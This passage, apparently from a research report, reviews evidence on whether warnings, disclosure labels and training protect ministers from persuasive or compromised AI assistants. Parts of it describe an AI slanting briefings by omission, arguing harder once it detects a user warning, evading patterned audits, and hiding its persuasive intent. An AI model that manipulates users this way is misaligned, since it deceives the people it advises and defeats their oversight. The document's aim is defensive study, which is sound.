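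Making people read the page might not solve the problem. Employees who completed an interactive lesson, which asked them questions about an email, had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one but didn't finish it. But people who finish an optional quiz may be more careful anyway. Each additional static lesson that people completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several. Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from training that employees had to take after failing twice.

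A demonstration can also leave people more confident. In the 2021 trial, 43 percent of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page said that it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some employees in the 2024 interviews had mistaken the test for a real attack and the training page for a sign that the IT department had stopped it, so they had learned that a click does no harm.

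*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the records of 19,341 university employees, who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

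Using the method behind the higher estimate, they found that the increase was 11.1 points when the next email used exactly the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 4.1 points when it used none of them. If the demonstration had taught people to recognize the trick that had just worked on them, the increase should have been smaller when the tactics were the same.

The size of the increase seemed to depend on what the page said. It was 0.1 points when the page both drew attention to the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report suspicious emails. It was 6.2 points when the page did neither and had no marked-up examples. Hydari and colleagues did not assign the pages at random, and everyone who clicked saw one, so these results are more useful for designing the next trial than as proof of what works. They still suggest that a demonstration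 should explain why the person fell for the message and give them something specific to do next time.

Shame is another risk. Lain and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees felt judged or ashamed after failing a test. Their own interviewees were mostly positive about the tests, but they were 25 volunteers at a company that had run such exercises for years. A minister has more to lose if people hear that they fell for a trick, and might then refuse further tests or hide a real mistake.

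### A demonstration for a minister

Clicking on a phishing link is clearly a mistake, but changing one's mind after reading a briefing may be reasonable. To show a minister that an AI system has misled them, a trainer therefore has to show that the system left out information that would have changed the minister's judgment, and that the minister hadn't noticed the omission.

Suppose the trainer picks a past decision, such as whether to extend an old shipbuilding subsidy. There are ten important findings, five on each side. An AI system writes a briefing that includes all five findings in favor but only the weakest one against. Every statement in it is accurate. The minister reads it and writes down a recommendation, how confident they are in it, and whether anything important seems to be missing. The trainer then shows the minister the other four findings.

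The exercise has worked if the minister recommended the subsidy, wrote that nothing was missing and now wants to change the recommendation. Like the questions about the fake stockbroker, the written answers stop the minister from deciding afterwards that they had suspected something all along. They also show that the minister's mistake was to judge the evidence on the page without asking how it was selected.

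The exercise should resemble ordinary work, because a minister who knows that a briefing is a test will read it more carefully than usual. But secretly slanting advice on a decision still being made would be unacceptable. The minister could instead agree in advance that one briefing in the next few months, on a matter already decided, will be misleading. Hospital employees in San Diego similarly knew that they would be tested, but not when.

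Some ministers will notice the omission, and the trainer has to be careful about what those ministers conclude. Hundreds of the hospital employees avoided seven simulated emails, then clicked on the eighth. Passing one test is weak evidence of being hard to fool, but it could easily strengthen the illusion the exercise was meant to remove. The trainer would do better to plan several tests of different difficulty, perhaps including a conversation with an AI system, than to stop after the first success.

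The discussion afterwards should be private and end with a specific habit, such as asking an official who hasn't used the assistant for the strongest evidence against its recommendation. A lesson given in person is also harder to skip than one on a web page. A month later, the trainer could check for excessive suspicion by giving the minister two more briefings, one with a similar omission and one that is complete.

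## Does warning people that an AI may persuade them reduce its effect?

In several recent experiments, warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them weakened its effect, by about half in the best cases. Telling them only that they were reading or talking to an AI made almost no difference. A warning takes a few sentences and could appear whenever a minister opens an AI assistant, whereas a misleading test briefing takes weeks to arrange and discuss.

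### Forewarning before AI

In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether warnings work by getting people to argue against a message before it arrives. They warned students about a message on a topic that mattered to the students, and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. In each of two experiments, the warned students were further from the message's position after receiving it than students who had received neither the warning nor the message, by about d = 0.75. Writing down their thoughts probably strengthened the students' resistance, so a warning that someone reads and clicks away may do less.

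*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled the forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses. One used attitudes measured after the warning but before the message, and the other used attitudes measured after both. In the table, d is positive when the warning moved people toward the message's position and negative when it moved them away.

| When researchers measured attitudes | Studies | Effect of the warning (d) |
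|---|---|---|
| Before the message, all studies | 20 | 0.37 |
| Before a message from an expert | 12 | 0.71 |
| Before a message from a peer | 3 | −0.04 |
| After the message, all studies | 17 | −0.38 |
| After a message on a topic with immediate personal consequences | 6 | −0.92 |
| After a message on a topic without them | 6 | −0.01 |
| After the message, with a distracting task following the warning | 3 | 0.20 (not significant) |

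The positive numbers mean that many people agreed with the message before they heard it. Wood and Quinn think people did this to avoid feeling gullible, because someone who has already moved toward a position can't be talked into it. The shift was largest when people expected an expert, and it disappeared when the researchers said the message had been canceled.

Once people received the message, the warning made them more resistant to it. The warning helped about equally whether it mentioned the persuader's intent, the position the message would take, or both. But warned people still ended up somewhat closer to the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message (d = 0.21), so the warning usually removed only part of the effect.

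The distraction result suggests that a warning works only if people can think about it. The large average effect for topics with personal consequences fits this explanation, since people think harder about such topics. However, that average depends partly on two experiments, of 20 and 40 people, with effects above d = 2. More thinking also doesn't necessarily improve judgment, since Wood and Quinn conclude that warnings bias people's thoughts in favor of the view they already hold.

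These results suggest that an aide should be careful how they word a warning about an AI system. Suppose a minister has to set a fishing quota and doesn't care much about it. If the aide says that a brilliant system is about to argue for a lower quota, the minister may lean toward a lower quota before reading its argument. This shift is probably temporary, but it could matter if the minister states a view at a meeting that morning. The aide would do better to explain why the system's advice might be slanted, and leave out how clever it is.

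### A four-sentence warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, read either the warning or nothing, and then exchanged at least three rounds of messages with a model instructed to change their mind. Afterward, they gave their opinion again.

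In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined answers to four opinion questions with a choice between two charities, one that works against gentrification and one that promotes zoning reform. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

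Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for. Their warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of the general warning. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the extra detail. Still, the result is encouraging for a ministry, because its staff may not know which side a compromised assistant favors.

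Averaged over both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). The average reduction in points was about 2.1 on the 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4), which is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which unwarned people moved on average. The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentages and the points separately, and attitude change among unwarned people varied a lot between issues and experiments. The 48 percent estimate is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

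The 8.4 points may also include some change that the model didn't cause. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This drift could look like persuasion because the model always argued against people's initial position, except when they started near the middle of the scale. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the drift should have affected warned and unwarned people equally.

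The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell only 0.8 points more with a warning than without one. Orchinik and Rand see this as a sign that the protection was targeted. But trust in AI generally is different from the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Every conversation was an attempt at persuasion, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would also have discounted a balanced answer.

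Participants read the warning shortly before their only conversation and answered the final questions right after it. The topics were political disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides. A warning might work differently on a factual question, such as whether a neighboring country has moved troops to the border.

### Playing a language model in training

A longer form of warning teaches people how a language model learns to produce persuasive text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this with LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which players act as a model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose the better of two acceptable answers, as a model does when it learns from human ratings. They also see examples of manipulation and produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

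The experiment had 274 participants, about half of whom watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI instead. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money without stating a cause, and one helped people book a hotel while prioritizing "Featured" hotels. The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they paid or chose a "Featured" hotel.

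People who played LLMimic had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045). Odds differ from percentages, so if 50 percent of untrained people were persuaded, 42 percent lower odds would mean about 37 percent of trained people were.

This result is promising but fragile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 65 percent lower odds, and each combination of training and chatbot had only about 46 people. The tutorial also differed from the video in several ways, so the benefit might come from the examples of manipulation rather than from playing the role of a model.

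The measure also counts refusing a children's charity as a success, just like refusing a swindler. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity one. Among people who paid, the trained group gave more to the charity than the untrained group (an average of $72 compared with $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). We would hope to see this pattern if training improved judgment, but the groups were small and excluded everyone who refused. The tutorial and the video reduced trust in AI by similar amounts.

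### Labels that say an AI wrote the text

Governments have mostly chosen a simpler measure, which is to require companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The European Union's AI Act has required this since August 2026. Disclosure has its uses, such as preventing a chatbot from posing as a voter, but it doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label (95 percent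 confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and it didn't differ significantly between the AI and human labels either.

People can rate a message poorly and still be influenced by it. This limits what we can conclude from some earlier studies that seemed to show that labels work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages they thought came from an AI rather than a human health authority. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants learned halfway through a session how a chatbot had been adapting to them. They rated it as less persuasive afterward, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

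### Motive and origin

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of notice in one experiment. In it, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same badge and was also told which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had been instructed to change their opinion and not to reveal that goal. The card quoted the instructions.

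Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the badge. When people also learned about the chatbot's goal, it rose by only 6.3 points. They reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. The researchers gave the chatbot no information about which notice people had seen, so it behaved the same way in every group.

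The badge may have failed partly because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 percent of each group, including the one without a notice, said they had talked with an AI. But this can't be the whole explanation. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, the label told many readers something they didn't know, and nearly all of them believed it, yet it didn't reduce the message's effect. Among readers who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message and only 31 percent thought an AI had.

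A better explanation is that knowing who wrote a message gives people little reason to doubt what it says. Gallegos and colleagues point out that their messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can find convincing whoever the author is. Knowing the author's motive, however, gives readers a reason to ask how the author chose the evidence. For example, a minister who reads six accurate findings in favor of a tariff learns little from a note that an AI compiled them, but would have a reason to ask for the findings on the other side if the note added that the AI's supplier owns a steel company.

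People also seem to need the motive spelled out. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that the chatbot represented "a campaign promoting this policy", but it still moved opinions by more than 12 points among those who didn't get the explicit notice.

Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved by about 6 points. Some of that change may have been warranted, since the chatbot did present evidence. But people learn from a warning only that something may be missing, not what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that their notice depends on the chatbot's operator being honest about its purpose, and that it may lose its effect as people get used to it. An intruder who has tampered with a minister's assistant won't supply the instructions, so the ministry would have to rely on a general warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested.

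A warning can be useful without mentioning a motive. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people AI recommendations in simulated medical tasks, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to follow the wrong recommendations when told how often the AI was wrong than when told how often it was right, although the two figures contain the same information. Unlike a label that only says the advice came from an AI, a stated error rate or motive gives people a reason to check it.

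### Warnings that did little

Warnings about an AI's motive don't always work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", the figure was still 55.5 percent.

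The drop of 5.7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, but the true drop could be as large as about 12 points. Even then, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance. The warning helped people notice the promotion, but many who noticed it still chose a promoted book. They may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be good.

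Warnings also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about political and social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

In the experiments where warnings worked, people had already stated an opinion on a political question and the AI openly argued for one side, so a warned person had a view to compare the arguments with and claims to object to. By contrast, few people have a prior opinion about which of several unfamiliar books to read, and an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the user's own sentence. Much of a minister's work with an assistant is similar. If the minister asks which five of 40 submissions to read before a meeting, or accepts the assistant's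 wording for a speech, the assistant can influence the result without making an argument that a warned minister would challenge.

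## Does a warning still work when the persuader is a trusted adviser?

A warning probably protects a minister less against a trusted AI assistant than against an open campaigner, because the warning helps only if the minister connects it with something the assistant has just said. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials who have relied on an AI system for months. The closest evidence comes from studies of shoppers, doctors and people advised by someone with a conflict of interest.

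### How a remark becomes a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people acquire and use knowledge about persuasion. This knowledge covers persuaders' motives and tactics, how those tactics work on the mind, and whether they are fair. People learn some of it by trying to persuade others themselves.

Suppose an assistant tells a minister that three neighboring governments have already adopted a policy. The minister may take this as a useful fact. But if the minister suspects that the assistant mentioned it to create pressure to conform, the same sentence looks like a tactic. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. The minister can then ignore the remark, ask which governments rejected the policy, or decide that the comparison is fair and accept it.

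According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on marketing research, Campbell and Kirmani showed in 2000 that whether people question a remark in this way depends on how easily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A long, helpful relationship reduces both. Everyone knows what a car salesman wants, but after months of accurate answers from an assistant, the obvious explanation for its remark is that it is relevant. The minister is also busy thinking about the policy, which leaves less attention for the assistant's motives.

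Flattery makes people even less likely to be suspicious. An article in The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted AI responses more when the responses flattered them or echoed their views. They often called these sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

In their e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues measured how often people noticed a chatbot steering them toward sponsored books. Without a warning, only 22 percent of participants reported any bias. Most of those who did could name a promoted book, so the difficulty was noticing the promotion at all. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 15 percent reported bias.

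Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61 to 41 percent, which was still above the 27 percent who chose one when the chatbot only listed those books first. That loss might be too large for a campaigner with one conversation, but it could matter less for an assistant that a minister consults every day, because the assistant will have many more chances to persuade.

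### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people will discount advice once they know what the adviser stands to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis, describes an experiment that tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion and made their own guess. Estimators always earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high.

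The coins were worth $18.16 on average. The table compares the advice with what the advisers privately believed.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Suggestion compared with the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

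Disclosure therefore more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect estimators to discount the advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict, which Cain calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), who published the research under the same title, concluded that people generally discount such advice too little.

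An AI system could exaggerate strategically even if it feels no guilt. If its training or instructions reward it for changing the user's mind, it could argue harder when it detects that the user has read a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's goal halved its effect, but the chatbot had no information about what people had read. With that information, it might have lost less of its influence.

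Another experiment in Cain's thesis shows how hard it can be to discount a suggestion. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave a suggested answer to each that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. Others read that it was random, or saw a vague notice like those in financial documents. The suggestions pulled students' answers strongly toward them, and the notices made no significant difference.

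The experiment had so few students in each group that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result makes sense. People can think of objections to a slanted argument about housing, but it is harder to object to a number, and someone who doesn't know the answer has no other estimate to start from. Similarly, a minister who knows that an assistant favors railways would know to raise its cost estimate for a new one, but not by how much.

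### When disclosure adds pressure

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they distrust. In the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two dice games with different prizes. In a pretest, 98 percent of people had preferred the first game. An adviser recommended one of the games to the chooser, then watched them choose. Some advisers could win a prize of their own only if the chooser picked the second, worse game.

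When the adviser didn't disclose this, 42 percent picked the worse game, compared with 76 percent when the adviser did. Among people whose adviser had recommended the worse game, those who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The problem persisted with larger prizes. With a top prize of $50, the share picking the worse game rose from 30 percent without disclosure to 75 percent with it.

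The effect of disclosure depended on who made it. In the third experiment, 75 percent of people picked the worse game when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53 percent when the researchers disclosed it privately, without the adviser's knowledge. Sah and colleagues also found that people felt less pressure if they could decide in private or change their minds later.

A minister is more likely to choose a policy to please a person than to please a chatbot. For example, a technology executive might give the minister early access to a model and openly say how much a government contract would mean to the company. It would help if a civil servant explained the company's interests before the meeting and the minister decided after the executive had left.

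Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make an adviser seem more qualified. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers who saw a blogger's disclosure inferred greater expertise and were more persuaded, unless they thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain point out that patients may take a drug company's payments to a doctor as evidence that the doctor is an expert on its drugs. Telling users that a steel company helped to train an AI assistant might likewise make the assistant's advice on steel tariffs seem better informed.

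Other experiments, however, found that disclosure reduces biased advice when advisers have a reputation to protect, when the people they advise can punish them, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, and people often learned afterwards that an adviser's number had been outside that range.

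Cain helped run the disputed experiments, so this isn't a neutral review, but the objection fits AI advice well. An assistant that cites only the accurate findings that favor one side never tells a lie that feedback would expose. Disclosure should work better for predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many legislators will vote for a bill. If the errors repeatedly favor the supplier's interests, the minister has a reason to doubt the next prediction.

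### Doctors who say promotion doesn't affect them

Drug company representatives resemble a trusted assistant more than advertisers do, because they visit doctors repeatedly, bring useful information and usually seem helpful. Despite years of scientific training, many doctors have the illusion of invulnerability and believe that these visits don't affect them. In a 2001 survey of young hospital doctors by Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 61 percent said that drug company promotion didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought that other doctors were equally unaffected.

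In a 1992 study, Orlowski and Wateska tracked a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the manufacturers paid for some of its doctors to attend symposiums at resorts. Most of the doctors had expected no effect, but use of one drug more than tripled and use of the other more than doubled. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, and the doctors may have learned something useful at the symposiums. But even if the new prescriptions were justified, most of the doctors had predicted their own behavior badly.

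Medical schools have tried teaching students and young doctors to deal with drug promotion. Evaluations of this teaching have mostly measured knowledge and attitudes, which can improve without changing what doctors prescribe. The evidence for limiting access is better. Larkin and colleagues reported in 2017 that the market share of promoted drugs fell by about 1.7 percentage points among doctors at 19 American academic medical centers that restricted visits from drug representatives, compared with similar doctors elsewhere. The change was small, but it didn't depend on doctors noticing a tactic. A ministry could similarly limit an AI assistant's role by letting it summarize submissions on a tariff but not recommend a rate.

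### Remembering the advice and forgetting the warning

A warning can also work at first and then fade faster than the advice. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. This is known as the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the message without connecting it to their reason for doubting it.

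*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, most of them from students, on discounted messages. Agreement with these messages rose slightly over time (d = 0.08), but it rose just as much among people who had received no message, so on average the discounted messages kept their influence without gaining any. Messages from credible sources lost some influence (d = −0.21), which reduced the advantage of a trustworthy source.

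Discounted messages gained influence (d = 0.25) when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and were able and motivated to think about the message. People who read strong arguments carefully before anything makes them suspicious may remember those arguments long after they have forgotten a later warning.

Both conditions could easily apply to a minister. Suppose a minister studies an AI-written briefing in March, and in April the security service reports that an intruder had altered the AI. A memo that says only "disregard the March briefing" may work in April but fail by June. The staff should instead tell the minister which claims were misleading and why, as the second AI did in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. They could also attach the correction to the briefing, so that anyone who rereads it sees both.

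Albarracín et al. (2017) report that weak arguments from a trusted source can gain influence later. A minister who trusts an AI assistant but finds its reasoning weak might remember only its conclusion a month later. Writing down the weakness when they notice it takes a minute and would prevent this.

### Suggestions in the user's own writing

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) reports experiments with biased autocomplete that come closest to how an official uses AI at work. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and genetically modified organisms. Their attitudes shifted toward the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

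According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three-quarters of the people who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced". This may be why the warnings failed. People may have understood the warnings without connecting them to the phrase on the screen. A suggestion of a few words looks like help with a sentence, so its meaning is unlikely to change in the way Friestad and Wright describe.

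Attitudes also changed among people who saw the suggestions but used none of them, so the effect can't come only from people adopting views they had endorsed in writing. Reading a suggestion may be enough to bring one side's reasons to mind and crowd out others. If so, deleting the assistant's wording before giving a speech wouldn't fully protect a minister.

Science News Explores reports that Naaman, one of the researchers, asks AI for help only after writing down some thoughts. An official could similarly write a short note on what they think and why before opening the assistant. The experiments didn't test this, but the official could at least check the note later to see whether their view had changed.

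Warnings worked better in the simulated medical tasks of Vicente and Matute, but they didn't remove the AI's influence. In the third experiment, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than those who had the AI's help and a warning. The task wasn't hard, since participants only had to judge whether an image contained more dark or light cells. In an earlier study with a similar task, people kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped using it. So taking a compromised assistant away from an official might not immediately remove its influence.

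### The cost of doubting good advice

An employee loses nothing by deleting a phishing email, because it contains nothing useful. But most of an AI assistant's advice is good, even if someone has tampered with it, because otherwise a minister would stop using it. A minister who doubts the assistant therefore risks rejecting good advice.

Suppose an assistant gives a minister 1,000 pieces of advice in a year and slants 10 of them. After training, the minister becomes suspicious of 60 percent of the slanted advice and 10 percent of the sound advice. The share of suspicions that are justified is

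(10 × 0.6) / (10 × 0.6 + 990 × 0.1) = 6 / 105 ≈ 6 percent.

If each check takes an hour and always gives the right answer, the staff will spend 105 hours to catch six slanted pieces of advice, and four will get through. That could be an excellent use of time if one of the six concerns a missile strike. But there is about a 40 percent chance that the staff will find nothing wrong in the first 15 checks. If that happens, the minister may conclude that the training was a waste of time and the assistant is reliable.

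Checking everything would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year, and would delay every decision. Checking a random tenth would take 100 hours. Any particular piece of slanted advice would then have a 90 percent chance of escaping, but the chance of catching at least one of the ten would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Random checks are therefore better at revealing that a system is compromised than at protecting any one decision. They help much less against an assistant that waits to slant its advice on a single important occasion, because the chance of catching it is only 10 percent. Checks that follow a pattern are easier to evade. If the minister questions only advice on defense, or only advice that sounds one-sided, an assistant with access to past conversations could learn to slant its advice on other subjects, or to make slanted advice sound calm and balanced.

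Some protection doesn't depend on users being suspicious. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested whether users could counter sponsored recommendations by adding an instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to their requests. The instruction removed the effect in all twelve models tested. The main exception was the recommendation of harmful sponsored products.

Those models had ordinary commercial instructions. An assistant controlled by an intruder might fill a table with weak alternatives or leave out an important column. A minister choosing a railway route could reduce that risk by having civil servants decide which routes and costs the table must include before anyone asks the assistant to fill it in.

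## Does resistance wear down under repeated attempts?

An assistant that a minister consults every working day has about 250 chances a year to change the minister's mind about a policy. Suppose that each conversation has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and that earlier conversations make no difference to later ones. The chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

Training that halved the chance per conversation would still leave

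1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71 percent.

To keep the yearly chance of persuasion to 10 percent, training would have to cut the chance per conversation to about 1 in 2,400. The AI warnings described earlier cut persuasion by about half.

This calculation assumes that the outcome of each conversation is independent of the others, but people remember their earlier conversations. Later attempts should succeed more often if resisting tires people or slowly erodes their confidence, and less often if it gives them practice. Some evidence supports both effects.

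### Arguing back when tired

The simplest argument that resistance wears down comes from research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs low with use. Arguing against a message takes effort, because people have to find contrary information and apply it. In *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) gave some participants a task meant to deplete their self-control, then had everyone read a message in favor of a policy they opposed. The depleted participants resisted the message less than the others, mainly when its arguments were specious.

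The blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011) summarizes four studies by Burkley (2008). In these studies, a tiring task made people easier to persuade, and resisting a message made them do worse on a later self-control task. The second result matters more here because it implies that resisting one argument leaves a person less able to resist the next. But Burkley found the larger effect with strong arguments, whereas Wheeler and colleagues found it with weak ones.

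Ego depletion itself has since become doubtful. Hagger and Chatzisarantis's own meta-analysis had put the effect at d = 0.62, but another team corrected for small-study bias and got a figure close to zero (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*). Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organized a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. According to *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, the effect was trivial and indistinguishable from zero.

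Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the replication may not have depleted anyone's self-control. In the original task, participants got used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to override the habit under more complicated rules while reading poor print. The replication kept only the complicated rules. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think a later large test at several sites does not settle whether the effect exists.

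Even if self-control can be depleted, that doesn't always help the persuader. In *Mindless resistance to persuasion*, Janssen and Fennis found across four experiments that people with low self-control could be harder to persuade when the situation offered a simple cue for refusing. In three small studies reported in *When attitudes and habits don't correspond*, depleted people agreed more with a message but were no more likely to change their behavior. Someone might still argue badly at the end of a 14-hour day, but these experiments are a poor basis for predicting that an assistant could wear down someone's resistance just by continuing to talk.

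### Hearing a claim again

Repetition can help a persuader even when it doesn't wear people down. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which Hasher and colleagues had people judge a mix of true and false statements, then judge another mix two and four weeks later. People rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

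Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated repetition's effect on perceived truth at g = 0.37 (g is similar to d). Neither knowing the relevant facts nor being paid for accuracy reliably protects people. Most studies repeated a statement no more than three times, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising.

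An AI assistant that someone uses every day could easily repeat a claim 27 times. A minister who keeps reading that a tariff will eliminate 40,000 jobs may start to treat the figure as common knowledge, even though nobody has argued for it. But the experiments mostly used short statements that participants couldn't judge, and repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. The minister could also believe the figure without changing their mind about the tariff.

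The remedy takes fairly little effort. Ye and colleagues report that the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement, and they recommend having people evaluate its truth at that point. The minister's staff could mark each new figure as checked or unchecked the first time it appears in a briefing.

### Two attacks on an inoculated belief

Most inoculation experiments use a single attack message, but *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?* (Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 2009) used two. The 433 participants were business students with a favorable view of cars or television sets made in Japan or the United States. Some read an inoculation that raised and refuted criticisms of the products. Everyone read an attack two weeks later and a second one two weeks after that, which either repeated the first or made a different case.

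On a seven-point scale, the inoculated students' average rating fell from 5.73 after the first attack to 5.46 after the second. They also produced somewhat fewer counterarguments. But in the main comparison after the second attack, the inoculated group still averaged 5.37, compared with 3.38 for the untreated group. Students who had read only supportive messages and those who had read a rebuttal after the first attack both averaged 4.81. Whether the second attack was new made no significant difference.

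The protection weakened but did not disappear. Time, rather than the second attack, may explain the decline, because every student received both attacks and the treatment was two weeks older by the second. A later experiment with three attacks found no significant decline from one to the next, though only about 30 people took part in that comparison. Both experiments used fixed messages weeks apart, so neither tested a persuader that adapts.

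### Resisting well and resisting badly

People who resist persuasion can still become more or less sure of their opinion. In experiments reported in *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004), students read a case for a new final exam that they would have to pass to graduate. They all read the same text and had to list counterarguments, but the researchers told some that it contained the strongest arguments available and others that it contained weak ones.

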